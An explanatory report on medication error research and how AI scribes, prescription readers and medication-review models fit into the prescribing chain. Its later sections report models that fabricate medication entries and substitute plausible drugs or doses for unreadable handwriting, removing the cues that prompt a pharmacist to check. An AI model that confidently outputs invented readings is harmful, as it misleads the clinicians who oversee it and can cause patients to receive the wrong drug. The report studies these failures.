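# What medication error research implies for AI in prescribing

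## How does a prescription reach a patient, and where does AI enter?

A medication error is a preventable mistake in prescribing, transcribing, dispensing, giving or monitoring a medicine, whether or not it harms anyone. The subject drew wide attention in 1999, when the US Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* estimated that medical errors of all kinds killed as many as 98,000 Americans a year. To prevent medication errors, hospitals and pharmacies have relied on legible orders, rules for writing doses, bans on ambiguous abbreviations, and checks by a second person.

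Those safeguards were designed for prescriptions that people write and check. By 2026, software does part of both jobs. AI systems draft notes from consultations, read prescriptions, review medication lists and, in Utah, renew prescriptions with no doctor involved. Whether an old safeguard still works depends on what it did and at which step.

### From the decision to the blood test

Suppose a doctor decides to treat a 70-year-old woman's rheumatoid arthritis with methotrexate, which arthritis patients take once a week and which can kill them if they take it daily. The doctor has to fit the drug and dose to her, and the typical error is to choose what would suit most people with her diagnosis but not her. The kidneys clear methotrexate, so a standard dose can build up to a toxic level if hers work poorly.

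The prescriber then writes the order, in this case methotrexate 10 mg by mouth once a week. Even when the decision is sound, the order may record it incorrectly. StatPearls' *Medication Dispensing Errors and Prevention* lists illegible handwriting, a wrong selection from a drop-down menu and confusion over dosing units among the common causes of error. With methotrexate, the dangerous mistake is entering "daily" instead of "weekly".

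Transcription means copying the instruction or converting it from one form to another. For example, a nurse enters a spoken order in the chart, pharmacy staff type a faxed prescription into their computer, or someone turns a doctor's shorthand into directions a patient can read. Each conversion can introduce an error in a drug name, number or frequency. Electronic prescribing removes some of this copying, though the pharmacy must still produce a label in plain language.

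The pharmacist then checks the order against the usual dose range, the woman's allergies and her other medicines. The typical error at this step is missing a problem, sometimes because the information that would reveal it, such as a kidney result, is in a record that the pharmacy cannot open. In dispensing, staff pick, count and label the tablets, and the usual mistake is picking the wrong strength or a look-alike box. Methotrexate, for example, comes in 2.5 mg and 10 mg tablets. If the label reads "take four tablets" and the box contains 10 mg tablets instead of 2.5 mg, she takes 40 mg instead of 10 mg.

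Administration is when a nurse gives the medicine in hospital or the patient takes it at home. Either of them can get the dose or the time wrong, or miss a dose. Monitoring comes last. Methotrexate, for example, can damage the liver and bone marrow, so patients taking it need regular blood tests. The typical error is that nobody orders the test or nobody acts on the result.

People at the later steps mostly check their work against the order, because they don't know what the doctor intended. *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* reports interviews with staff in an Australian health district about errors linked to electronic records. Pharmacists caught such errors while reviewing orders, and nurses caught them in routine checks before giving a drug. But some staff said nurses found this hard because they had to work out the intended prescription from the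 recorded one. An early error can therefore pass through later steps unnoticed, because it looks to the nurse like an instruction.

### Error, near miss and harm

The standard definition of a medication error comes from *About Medication Errors*, by the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP). It covers any avoidable event that "may cause or lead to" the wrong use of a medicine, or a patient's injury, while a professional, patient or consumer has control of the medicine. Because the definition says "may", a wrong order counts as an error even if a pharmacist catches it immediately.

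A near miss is an error that someone catches before it reaches the patient. The NCC MERP (2022) index for grading errors defines harm as impairment of the body's or mind's function or structure, or pain resulting from it. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, B an error that never reached the patient, C and D errors that reached the patient without harm, E to H increasing degrees of harm, and I an error that may have contributed to a death. If the woman takes one double dose of methotrexate and stays well, that is an error without harm, and it is not a near miss because it reached her.

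The index also classifies an error of omission as one that reaches the patient. This matters a great deal for software that writes records, because if a medicine drops off a list and the patient goes without it, the error counts as having reached her, not as intercepted.

### Why error rates rarely compare

Researchers count errors in three main ways, and the results differ wildly.

Incident reports capture only the errors that staff notice and choose to report. In chart review, trained reviewers read patients' records, which reveals bad orders but not a syringe that a nurse filled wrongly and charted as correct. The studies in *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* used direct observation, in which an observer follows the nurse, notes each dose and compares the notes with the prescription. This method is very good at finding administration errors, but it misses prescriptions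 that were wrong from the start. If a nurse accurately gives a tenfold overdose as ordered, the observer records no error.

*Paediatric medication incident reporting* (2024) compared the medication errors that occurred at two Australian children's hospitals with those that staff reported. Researchers audited 7,785 patient records and found 11,302 prescribing errors, of which staff had reported 36. They also watched nurses give 5,137 doses and counted 2,883 administration errors, including 144 that they linked to actual harm. Staff had reported none of those. Much of the underreporting probably reflects failure to notice errors rather than reluctance to report them, since staff had detected only 26% of the potentially serious prescribing errors. The pattern extends beyond children's wards. Across the 28 comparative studies in *Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods*, direct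 observation found the most drug-related problems and incident reports found the fewest.

Even within one method, error rates can mislead because they depend on the denominator. In *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry?*, the error rate per patient-day was twice the rate per ordered medication, because one faulty order among several makes the whole day count as faulty. In *How to get over with medication errors underestimation?*, observers on three bone-marrow transplant wards found at least one error in 98.8% of intravenous doses, but rates like that depend heavily on whether a study counts lapses such as poor sterile technique or a late dose. Nurses who know that someone is watching may also take more care than usual, a bias that *Intravenous Medication Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients* discusses.

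If a hospital installs an AI tool and its incident reports then double, the reports alone are not enough to tell whether the hospital has become more dangerous or its staff more attentive.

### How much harm, and at which step

The best current estimate of the scale of preventable harm from medicines comes from a review for the World Health Organization (WHO), *Global burden of preventable medication-related harm in health care* (Panagioti, Hodkinson and colleagues, 2024). The review pooled 100 studies of 487,162 patients and estimated that 5% of patients suffer such harm. About a quarter of that harm was severe or potentially life-threatening.

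The pooled estimate of 5% is higher than the roughly 2% obtained by dividing the 10,237 patients harmed by the 487,162 studied, because the method averages over studies more than over patients. In the estimate for high-income countries, each of the 70 studies had a weight between 1.3% and 1.5%, although the smallest had 156 patients and the largest nearly 100,000. Results also varied greatly between studies, and most of the evidence came from hospitals. One in 20 is therefore reasonable only as an order of magnitude for hospital patients.

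The same review breaks the harm down by step. *Medication errors* (Connelly and Cotterell, 2021) charts English figures that count errors (237 million a year) rather than harm, so the two are hard to compare directly.

| Step | Share of errors in England (Connelly and Cotterell) | Share of preventable harm worldwide (Panagioti and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | 21.3% | 53% |
| Transcription | no separate figure | 7% |
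| Dispensing | 15.9% | 4% |
| Administration | 54.4% | 22% |
| Monitoring | 7.0% | 36% |

The remaining 1.4% of English errors occur when patients move between care settings. The harm column adds up to more than 100% because each figure comes from a different set of pooled studies. The two columns also describe different populations, because 71% of the English administration errors happen in care homes, which the WHO review excluded.

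Administration produces most of the errors, but the great majority of those are minor, about 119 million out of 129 million in the English estimate. Prescribing produces fewer errors but more than half of the harm. Most current uses of AI are in prescribing, where they help with the decision, the note and the order. This is the step where a mistake does the most harm and where a good tool could help most.

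### Strong and weak safeguards

Safety specialists rank safeguards by how little they depend on people's attention. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US nonprofit, uses three levels. ECRI's *Implement High-Leverage and Layered Risk-Reduction Strategies Using ISMP’s Hierarchy of Effectiveness* explains them with examples.

The measures at the top make an error impossible or nearly so. Syringes for feeding tubes have a fitting that will not connect to an intravenous line. Ordering software can contain a hard stop, which blocks an order until someone changes the order or obtains special authorisation. ISMP gives the example of vincristine, a chemotherapy drug that belongs in a vein and is usually fatal in the spinal canal. The software does not let anyone change the route. ISMP also puts automation such as barcode scanning at this level.

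The middle level holds standard order sets, second checks, warnings and checklists. These lower the odds of an error, but people can override them, skip them or stop paying attention to them. The bottom level holds rules, training, reference material and reminders to be more careful. ISMP's objection to rules is that people frequently break them. Hospitals still often use bottom-level measures as their only defence.

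The strength of the classic safeguards depends on how a hospital implements them. Asking doctors to write legibly is a plea for more care, the weakest kind of measure, while replacing handwriting with electronic ordering is computerisation, one of the strongest. Dose-writing rules forbid trailing zeros (1.0 mg can be misread as 10 mg) and naked decimals (.5 mg can be misread as 5 mg). Abbreviation bans cover error-prone forms such as U for units. Both are weak when they are only rules on a ward poster, but they become constraints, which are stronger, when software formats every dose itself or rejects banned abbreviations.

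Rankings of safety measures differ on double checks. ISMP ranks them in the middle, as a form of redundancy, but its examples of weak measures include a policy that two people must check all children's preparations, presumably because a policy alone doesn't make anyone check properly. The Minnesota Department of Health's *Mistake Proofing Intervention Effectiveness Hierarchy* puts double checks in the weakest group. ISMP Canada's *Rank Order of Error Reduction Strategies* groups them with reminders and checklists, above rules and education. All three rank double checks below designs that block the error.

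### Where AI comes in

AI can now be involved in the methotrexate prescription at six points. During the consultation, an AI scribe, software that listens and drafts the clinical note, may record the drug and dose before the doctor types anything. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial in which two scribes improved some measures of doctors' burnout, though both produced clinically significant inaccuracies. The doctor may also ask a chatbot how to adjust the dose for weak kidneys.

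At the pharmacy, software can read a handwritten or faxed prescription and fill in the order form, and a model can rewrite the doctor's shorthand as directions for the label. Both tasks are transcription, the step where a changed word or digit can go unnoticed and harm the patient.

Months later, a model may check the woman's whole medication list for hazards. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system on real English patient records. Finally, when the tablets run out, software may handle the renewal. In a pilot, Utah became the first US state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor, and the state's medical board wants the pilot halted (Constantin, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026).

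The most reliable figures on AI adoption are for American doctors. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 of them in January and February 2026. Over 80% reported using AI professionally, double the share in 2023. Nearly 40% used it to summarise research and standards of care, up 26 percentage points since 2024. In November, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported on another survey in which many physicians used AI to make clinical decisions.

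Doctors reported their own use, and "using AI" can mean a scribe at every visit or one question a month, so the figures do not measure how many prescriptions involve AI. There is less evidence on pharmacists. *Nearly three-quarters of pharmacists concerned about use of AI in practice* (Krol, 2026) reports on a British survey with roughly 140 respondents, and its headline results concern attitudes rather than use.

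Most of the newer tools use a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text. The model calculates how likely each possible word fragment is to come next, picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. Training sets those probabilities, so the model tends to produce what usually comes next in similar text, which may not be true of the particular patient.

For a rule-based alert, a person writes a rule in advance (if the drug is methotrexate and the frequency is daily, show a warning), and the software applies it the same way every time. It gives no warning about a hazard that nobody wrote a rule for.

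Normand and colleagues used both kinds of software. Ten fixed prescribing rules flagged 8,326 of 200,000 patients for possible hazards. The language model received a patient's coded history, without a drug reference, and wrote out the problems it identified and what to do about them. It can cover many more kinds of problem than ten rules can, but its answer can change from one run to the next. The researchers ran it ten times per patient to measure how often this happened.

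This difference affects where AI belongs in the ranking of safeguards. ISMP places automation near the top partly because it reduces variation, and software that refuses a daily methotrexate order belongs there. A language model's draft that a doctor must read and correct belongs nearer the middle, with warnings and double checks, because it still depends on the doctor's attention, however advanced the model is.

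## What did replacing handwriting fix, and what new errors did it create?

For most of the twentieth century, doctors wrote prescriptions by hand and pharmacists deciphered them. In much of the world, electronic prescribing has removed that step by having the prescriber select a drug and dose on a screen. But prescribers can select the wrong drug or dose, and the resulting order is perfectly legible. AI can now transcribe the remaining handwritten prescriptions, but anything it misreads will also appear in clear type.

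### How handwriting causes an error

In June 1995 the Texas cardiologist Ramachandra Kolluru prescribed Ramon Vasquez 20 mg of Isordil, a drug for angina, every six hours. The pharmacist misread the handwritten name as Plendil, a blood pressure drug, and dispensed it with the same directions. Vasquez therefore took 80 mg a day, eight times the recommended maximum for Plendil, as California Healthline's *FATAL Rx* reported. He had a heart attack a day after starting the tablets and died several days later, aged 42. A jury ordered the doctor and the pharmacy to split $450,000 in damages. The medical journal CMAJ relayed a report that this was probably the first US verdict to find a physician negligent solely because of handwriting.

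It is less certain that the mix-up killed Vasquez. In Healthcare Risk Management's *Poor handwriting on scrip brings negligence ruling*, Kolluru's lawyer, Max Wright, insisted that it had not. Wright interviewed the jurors afterwards and concluded that they had decided the case on the prescription because they couldn't read it.

Twenty milligrams every six hours is an ordinary dose of Isordil but makes no sense for Plendil, so a pharmacist who compared the name with the dose could have caught the mistake.

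At the trial, the defence called a physician who testified that he could read the prescription. The jurors told Wright that once the physician said this, they dismissed the rest of his testimony. He may well have been telling the truth, though. Wright acknowledged that the physician could read it better than a layman because he knew which drugs and doses to expect. Experienced readers fill in unclear letters from what usually appears on prescriptions. This lets them read most bad handwriting, but it can also make them mistake one drug for another without noticing.

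Estimates of how often prescriptions are illegible depend heavily on who reads them and how strict the reader is. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (Abdullah and Mamun, 2026) cites a survey of 900 prescriptions in Bangladesh that found illegible handwriting in nearly half. Handwriting is also still used in richer countries. The pharmacist James Andrews writes in *Handwritten outpatient prescriptions* (2025) that family doctors in England issue more than 95% of their prescriptions electronically, but that most hospital outpatient prescriptions are still on paper. Only 2% of hospitals have a dedicated electronic system for them.

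### What electronic prescribing fixed

Some of the best before-and-after evidence from ordinary clinics comes from Rainu Kaushal and colleagues' 2010 paper, *Electronic Prescribing Improves Medication Safety in Community-Based Office Practices*. The researchers followed 15 prescribers in New York who adopted electronic prescribing and 15 who stayed on paper, and reviewed thousands of their prescriptions at the start and again a year later. Errors fell from 42.5 to 6.6 per 100 prescriptions among the adopters but barely changed among those who stayed on paper, going from 37.3 to 38.4. Illegibility problems, counted separately, fell from 87.6 per 100 prescriptions to zero among the adopters.

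The comparison with the paper group makes it unlikely that a general improvement in prescribing explains the result. But the prescribers weren't randomly assigned, 15 is a small sample, and the main result counts errors rather than injuries.

A likely explanation for the fall from 42.5 to 6.6 is that the software requires a dose and a frequency before it sends a prescription, and warns about some bad choices. Better legibility can't explain the fall, because both figures exclude illegibility errors.

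In a 2014 review, Teryl Nuckols and colleagues pooled 16 hospital studies and found roughly half as many medication errors with electronic ordering as with paper. In the six studies that also counted preventable injuries from medicines, those injuries fell by about half too. Most of the studies compared hospitals before and after the switch, so other changes there may explain some of the improvement.

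The evidence outside hospitals is thinner. In *E-prescribing and medication safety in community settings*, Cassidy, Boulos and colleagues (2023) noted that researchers had not extensively examined e-prescribing in the community. In hospitals, the problem has shrunk but persists. Bone (2026) points out in *Are electronic prescribing systems as safe as we think?* that prescribing errors remain a significant source of preventable harm, even though electronic systems are now embedded across NHS hospitals.

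### Errors that the screen introduced

Ross Koppel and colleagues drew attention to the new errors in 2005 with *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*. They surveyed 261 junior doctors at a large American teaching hospital, ran interviews and focus groups, and identified 22 ways the ordering system made errors more likely.

Some errors came from fragmented displays. A doctor might have to go through up to 20 screens to see all of one patient's medicines. Others happened because the system listed the tablet sizes that the pharmacy stocked, and some doctors took these for recommended doses. Doctors also had to enter a new dose and cancel the old one in separate steps, and if they forgot to cancel, the patient was left with both doses. The study relied on what doctors reported about one ageing system, so it is good evidence that these errors happen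 but doesn't reliably measure how often.

Twenty years later, ISMP's *Guidelines for Safe Electronic Communication of Medication Information* (2025) list several of the same hazards. One is picking the neighbouring item in a list. If a doctor types only "met" or "meth10", the menu shows similar names together, and people have selected the wrong one. ISMP wants software to narrow the search to a single drug or, failing that, to require at least five letters. Five letters is a modest safeguard, because "metho" still matches both methotrexate and methocarbamol, a muscle relaxant.

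Some software also sorts doses by their first digit, which gives 1 mg, 10 mg, 2 mg, 20 mg. A prescriber who means to select 1 mg but clicks one line too low then orders ten times the intended dose. If the doses were sorted by strength, the same slip would select 2 mg.

Electronic prescriptions can also contradict themselves, because they have structured fields for the drug, dose and frequency, and usually a box for free-text notes. Suppose the doctor treating the woman with arthritis selects "daily" in the frequency field for methotrexate and types "Mondays only" in the notes. The note is correct, and taking the drug daily could kill her. If the pharmacy's screen shows the note somewhere inconspicuous, staff may follow the frequency field. ISMP advises providing enough structured fields that doctors seldom need free text, and displaying notes prominently.

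None of these errors is obvious from the prescription itself. A badly handwritten "Plendil" might at least make someone look more closely, but a drug that a doctor picked from the wrong line of a menu is as legible as the right one.

### A 39-fold overdose in San Francisco

In 2013 a hospital at the University of California, San Francisco, gave a 16-year-old boy about 39 times his usual dose of the antibiotic Septra. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, reconstructed the case in *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The boy had a rare genetic disease and took one Septra tablet twice a day to prevent infections. Each tablet contained 160 mg of trimethoprim, the ingredient doctors use to set the dose.

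The patient weighed 38.6 kg, and hospital policy called for dosing by weight in children under 40 kg. The doctor ordered 5 mg per kilogram, which came to 193 mg. No tablet matches that amount, so the pharmacist, following another policy, asked her to re-enter the order as 160 mg. She typed 160, but the unit was still mg/kg, so the software multiplied 160 by 38.6 and got 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets.

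Five more checks stood between that order and the boy.

| Check | What happened | Why it did not stop the overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to the doctor | The software warned of an overdose and she dismissed the warning | It looked much like the trivial warnings she saw all day |
| Pharmacist's review | He dismissed an alert too and approved the order | He had asked for 160, and the order showed 160, next to the wrong unit |
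| Dispensing robot | It packed 38½ tablets | It followed the order and had no limit on the number of tablets |
| Barcode scan | It confirmed the drug and the dose | It compared the tablets with the order, and the order was wrong |
| Nurse | She found the number strange but gave the tablets | A doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and the scan agreed with it |

The boy swallowed all of them. Hours later he had a seizure and briefly stopped breathing, but he recovered.

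The robot and the scanner are designed to protect patients from a wrong box or a miscount, and they worked, delivering exactly what the order specified. The alerts were the only automated step that compared the order with a sensible dose, and two people had learned to click past them. When the nurse became suspicious, the earlier approvals seemed like evidence against her doubts, even though none of them was independent of the order.

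ISMP now recommends two fields for weight-based orders, a required one for the dose per kilogram and one where the software calculates the total dose. If a doctor typed 160 into the first field, the second would show 6,176 mg. This makes the error easier to notice, but the doctor still has to check the total.

On paper, the doctor would probably have written "one tablet twice a day", and a pharmacist counting out 38½ tablets by hand would have had plenty of time to question the dose. This is a guess, though, because we can't tell from one case how often paper led to overdoses this large.

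### How well AI reads prescriptions

Where paper is still used, software can now read the handwriting. The newest software uses vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. These models do well when the writing is neat. In *Comparative evaluation of handwriting recognition by large language models*, Jacobs, Beca and colleagues (2026) asked 33 pharmacists and pharmacy technicians at a Dutch hospital to copy out a list of ten medicines, then gave photographs of the lists to three OpenAI models. The best, GPT-4.1, scored a median of 38.5 out of 40.

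It misread the dose or frequency in 3% of simple entries, 27% of those with specific times and 35% of those with "as needed" instructions. Unusual directions are hard to guess from context, and they are also the ones for which patients most need an accurate label.

Real prescriptions are much harder. In *RxLens*, Jagatap, Merugu and Comar (2025) used 1,469 handwritten prescriptions to test a system that Amazon built to turn photographed prescriptions into pharmacy orders. Given the photograph, the recognised text and a product catalogue, the model extracted the right drug name for 57% of medicines, the right name and dosage form for 41%, and the right name, form and strength for 18%. The last figure was just 31% for printed prescriptions, so handwriting only partly explains the low score. When the system matched medicines against the catalogue, its first suggestion was the right product 38%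 of the time.

That system used a language model from 2024. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four much newer models on 200 real prescriptions from Indian clinics, with each model reading every prescription three times. On the table of medicines, which covers names, frequencies, durations and similar details, scores ran from 47% for Claude Opus 5 to 58% for GPT-5.6. A near miss in a medicine field earns nothing, and the score includes the active ingredient, which the model has to know because the prescription rarely gives it. The scores therefore don't measure the share of prescriptions that a pharmacist could use.

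Each model also fabricated between 446 and 600 medication entries over 600 readings, or roughly one per reading. Most gave the wrong active ingredient for a brand that was on the page, and fewer were wholly invented drugs. A wrong ingredient can still cause harm, because software that checks for interactions would then check the wrong drug.

### Losing the cue to telephone

When a pharmacist can't read a word on a prescription, the sensible response is to call the prescriber. If software replaces that word with a legible but wrong one, the pharmacist no longer has a reason to call. Handwriting that AI misreads may therefore be more dangerous than handwriting that nobody can read.

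The Texas case is an objection to this argument, because the pharmacist had the original scrawl and dispensed Plendil anyway. Illegible writing prompts a telephone call only when the reader realizes they might be misreading it.

Older text-recognition software often makes that uncertainty obvious. Abdullah and Mamun tried one program that read the brand name "Napa Extend" as "e. Nopa Euknd", which no pharmacist would mistake for a medicine. Vision-language models are more likely to produce something plausible. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) altered characters in Ancient Greek and Arabic texts to test whether software would transcribe what was on the page. All five vision-language models deviated more from the displayed text than the two traditional systems did.

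*WildHandBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 500 handwritten documents. In one example, a clinical note told the patient to continue oral medication without naming any. A human reader put question marks where the writing was unclear, but Gemini 3.1 Pro named two drugs, pinaverium and mesalazine, and gave a dose for the first. Both are bowel medicines and the note concerned a bowel complaint, so the invented drugs fit the rest of the page.

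The researchers chose that example as an extreme one, and their statistics are less dramatic. They classed an error as driven by expectation if a separate language model rated the wrong text as more probable than the right text. Overall, 49% of human errors fit this definition, compared with 63% to 91% for the models, but most of that gap came from tables and formulas. On ordinary text, the human figure was 67%, higher than for eight of the 18 models. People also guess from context, as the Texas pharmacist probably did, but the difference that matters for safety is that they sometimes write a question mark instead.

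Jacobs and colleagues found an error that is harder to catch than the Texas one. GPT-4.1 sometimes misread ciprofloxacin 500 mg, an antibiotic, as 30 mg. Ciprofloxacin doesn't come in that strength, and the model changed the drug to gliclazide, a diabetes medicine. The Texas pharmacist got the name wrong but left a dose that didn't fit it, which a later checker could notice. By changing the drug, GPT-4.1 removed the mismatch, so a pharmacist who saw only the output would find a plausible drug at a plausible dose. A patient with an infection could then receive a drug that lowers blood sugar.

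The argument is sound about the mechanism, though the size of the effect in practice is unknown. Comparing how often pharmacists telephone prescribers with and without an AI reading would settle this, but none of these studies made that comparison.

### Can software say that it cannot read?

The obvious response is to build systems that report low confidence or decline to answer. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this on damaged documents, including prescriptions. They rewarded it for transcribing clear characters, marking partly hidden ones and leaving a space for unreadable ones. On their test's measure of accuracy without invented text, it scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o, a much larger model.

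General-purpose models are less reliable at declining to answer. In tests by Somil and colleagues, the four models filled in 7% to 21% of the fields that the prescription left blank. They attempted 76% to 81% of the hard-to-read fields and earned only 58% to 63% of the available credit on those attempts. They skipped hard-to-read fields more often than clear ones, which suggests some selectivity, but a pharmacist can't tell from a blank in the output whether the original field was empty or the writing was unclear.

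A confidence score averaged over a whole page can hide a misread drug line. Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, tested a phone app that rejected a photograph when its average confidence in reading the text fell below 0.87. Most of the text on a prescription may be printed letterhead, which is easy to read, so one garbled drug line barely lowers the average. In 15 photographs the software detected no prescription line at all, and 11 of them still passed the confidence check. The test used made-up prescriptions in one person's handwriting, but any system that averages over the page will have this weakness.

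Abdullah and Mamun scored each medicine line separately instead. Their app compares the handwriting with 27,880 registered brands and estimates the probability of each active ingredient. It accepts a reading if the probability is 99.5% or higher, shows the question "Is this X?" if it is between 90% and 99.5%, and otherwise leaves the line to the doctor. On 89 lines from real prescriptions, it accepted the right ingredient for 36% and a wrong one for 2.2%.

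The error rate was higher among accepted readings alone, of which about one in 17 was wrong. In one case the app read Napa, a paracetamol syrup, as morphine. Because the app is cautious, 62% of medicine lines in simulated consultations still needed a manual check. A busy clinic might lower the threshold to save time. At 98%, the app accepted more correct readings, but the share of lines with a wrong accepted reading rose to 7.9%.

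A pharmacist could recover some of the lost cue by seeing the original handwriting beside the software's reading. Jagatap and colleagues' system shows customers the part of the prescription that each suggestion came from. It found a region for 75% of handwritten medicines, and 87.5% of those regions were correct.

A system that asks for confirmation can still influence the user's answer. While testing the app, Abdullah tapped yes when it suggested "Relaxo", a muscle relaxant, for a line that read "Rolac 25", a painkiller, even though he had labelled the handwriting himself.

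## Why does a trailing zero cause tenfold errors, and does the rule matter when software writes the dose?

A prescription for the right drug can still be dangerous if someone misreads the dose. Two well-known causes are the trailing zero, as in 1.0 mg, and the naked decimal, as in .5 mg. The main US hospital accreditor has banned both since 2004 because people can miss the decimal point, so the ban still matters when software writes a dose that a person will read. It doesn't help if the software has the wrong dose to begin with.

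### How a missed mark changes the dose

A reader who misses the decimal point in 1.0 mg, perhaps because it is faint or falls on a ruled line, sees 10 mg. The error is tenfold because the 1 moves from the ones place to the tens place, and each decimal place is worth ten times the one to its right. In the same way, 1.00 mg is misread as 100 mg.

A reader who misses the point in .5 mg sees 5 mg, again ten times too much. A reader can still miss the point in 0.5 mg, but would then see "05 mg", which is odd enough to prompt a second look.

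The abbreviation U, for units, can cause a tenfold error even without a decimal point, because a U can look like a zero and 4U of insulin is then read as 40. ISMP (2024) includes all three misreadings in its list of error-prone abbreviations and dose formats, along with less obvious ones. For example, people have mistaken the m in "10mg" for one or two zeros because no space separates it from the number.

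### Why children are at greater risk

In adults, a tenfold overdose often requires an obviously wrong quantity, such as a handful of tablets. But according to PSNet's *Medication Overdose*, the volumes for children tend to be so small that even ten times too much may not look suspicious. For example, a nurse who draws up 2 mL instead of 0.2 mL can still use a small syringe.

It is less clear whether children also suffer more medication errors than adults. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* (2026) cites a risk up to three times higher. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) gives roughly equal rates but a much higher potential for harm in children.

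The harm from a tenfold error depends on the drug as well as the patient. For some medicines, the harmful dose is not far above the effective one, so a tenfold error goes well past it. *Mix-ups with decimal points can lead to ten-fold dosing errors* (Pharmacy Technician's Letter) gives the example of the blood thinner Coumadin (warfarin), where reading 1.0 mg as 10 mg could cause serious bleeding. Opioids are another example. *Study Finds Medication Errors Common* (ABC News, 2001) reported that a nine-month-old girl at Children's Hospital in Washington died that year after receiving 5 mg of morphine instead of the 0.5 mg her doctor had prescribed.

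A tenfold error is also harder to notice when the wrong dose would be right for some other patients. One fentanyl patch releases 12.5 micrograms of the opioid an hour, and a patient who is used to opioids might need 125. Pharmacy Times' *Preventing 10-fold Dosage Errors* describes how the manufacturer named the patch Duragesic-12, without the decimal, to avoid this confusion.

### What the rules require

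ISMP compiled its list from misreadings reported to its national error-reporting programme. Its main rules for doses are that 1 mg should never be written as 1.0 mg, and 0.5 mg should never be written as .5 mg. Prescribers should also spell out "units", leave a space between the number and the unit, and use commas in doses of 1,000 units or more. ISMP applies these rules to handwriting, electronic prescriptions, printed labels and the screens of ordering software.

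The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has a shorter and more forceful list. It issued an alert about abbreviations in 2001 and a year later required hospitals to list the ones to avoid. In 2004 it created its own "Do Not Use" list, which includes trailing zeros, naked decimals and U.

The Joint Commission's *Facts about the Official "Do Not Use" List of Abbreviations* (2015) allows trailing zeros that show how precise a measurement is in laboratory results, lesion sizes on scans, and catheter and tube sizes, but never in medication orders. The 2015 rules covered handwriting, preprinted forms and free text typed into a computer. They exempted preprogrammed software, although the commission urged hospitals to remove dangerous formats from it when they bought or upgraded a system. The commission has since reorganised its standards and removed more than 700 requirements in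 January 2026, according to the trade journalist Alyx Arnett. A hospital should therefore check the current manual before relying on the 2015 wording.

A simpler precaution is to avoid decimals where they make no clinical difference. Patient Safety Solutions' *10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2012) gives the example of a calculated dose of 72.2 mg. For most drugs, the extra 0.2 mg does nothing for the patient, but if someone misses the decimal point, the dose becomes 722 mg. In Drug Topics' *Tenfold errors can lead to tragedy* (2006), Michael Cohen, then ISMP's president, said that very few medications have doses that can't be rounded.

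### What causes tenfold errors

Timothy Lesar, a hospital pharmacist in New York State, reviewed 200 medication orders involving dose calculations at a 631-bed teaching hospital. Children had 4.94 errors per 1,000 patient-days and adults had 0.13, a 38-fold difference (University of Virginia, 2015). Much of that gap probably arises because doctors calculate far fewer doses for adults. Misplaced decimal points accounted for 27.9% of the children's errors, and in another 16.3% the prescriber had not divided the daily total into separate doses (University of Virginia, 2015).

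The largest count of tenfold errors comes from Doherty and McDonnell (2012), in *Tenfold medication errors*. They searched five years of incident reports from a children's hospital in Toronto and found 252 tenfold errors among 6,643 medication reports. Twenty-two of the 252 described harm to a patient. Morphine came up most often.

Patient Safety Solutions' *More 10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2021) reports that wrong calculations and wrongly programmed pumps were the most common sources. On many pumps the zero, the decimal point and the "enter" key sit close together, so a nurse can easily press two at once. Paper orders often contributed to errors, but almost as many got past electronic ordering. Staff, patients or families caught 123 of the 252 errors before they reached the patient. Almost 30% of the errors were underdoses, which can be just as serious as overdoses if a child with a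 severe infection gets a tenth of the antibiotic needed.

More than a third of the Toronto errors arose while someone was giving the drug. By then, the pharmacist and the ordering software have finished their checks.

Because the study relied on incident reports, its count of 252 is a minimum. Lesar told Drug Topics in 2006 that staff at his hospital dealt with potential tenfold errors once or sometimes twice a day, and that layers of review caught most of them. Even one a day adds up to more than 1,800 in five years. His hospital also treated adults, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that most tenfold errors never appear in a report.

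### Do the bans reduce harm?

The case for the bans rests on a convincing mechanism, reports of real misreadings and professional agreement. When the Joint Commission invited comments on its list, more than 80% of the 5,227 responses supported it, according to *The Official "Do Not Use" List*. None of this evidence shows how many injuries the bans have prevented.

Many hospitals also did not follow the rules. *Adding to ‘do not use’ list requirement is dropped* gives a non-compliance rate of 27% in the commission's inspections, one of the highest for any requirement.

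The Toronto causes suggest that the bans could prevent only some errors, even with perfect compliance. The bans can keep someone from misreading a correct dose, but they don't prevent the two most common sources of error, wrong calculations and wrongly programmed pumps.

Some direct evidence supports removing the calculation. Patient Safety Solutions' *Weight Based Dosing in Children* (2017) describes a study in which some prescribers used a card with precalculated doses and others used one that listed milligrams per kilogram. The precalculated doses did not reduce prescribing errors overall, but they were strongly associated with fewer tenfold errors. The bans are still worth keeping, since writing 1 mg instead of 1.0 mg takes no extra effort and the mechanism is hard to dispute.

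### When AI writes a dose for someone else to use

A nurse can miss the decimal point in "1.0 mg" just as easily when an AI system drafted the discharge letter as when a doctor did. Typing makes the point clearer than handwriting does, but the letter may later be faxed, and a smudge can hide the point.

Software also produces trailing zeros readily. The programming language Python displays the result of 15.2 × 100 as 1520.0. A language model may write 1.0 mg because its training text includes doses in that form.

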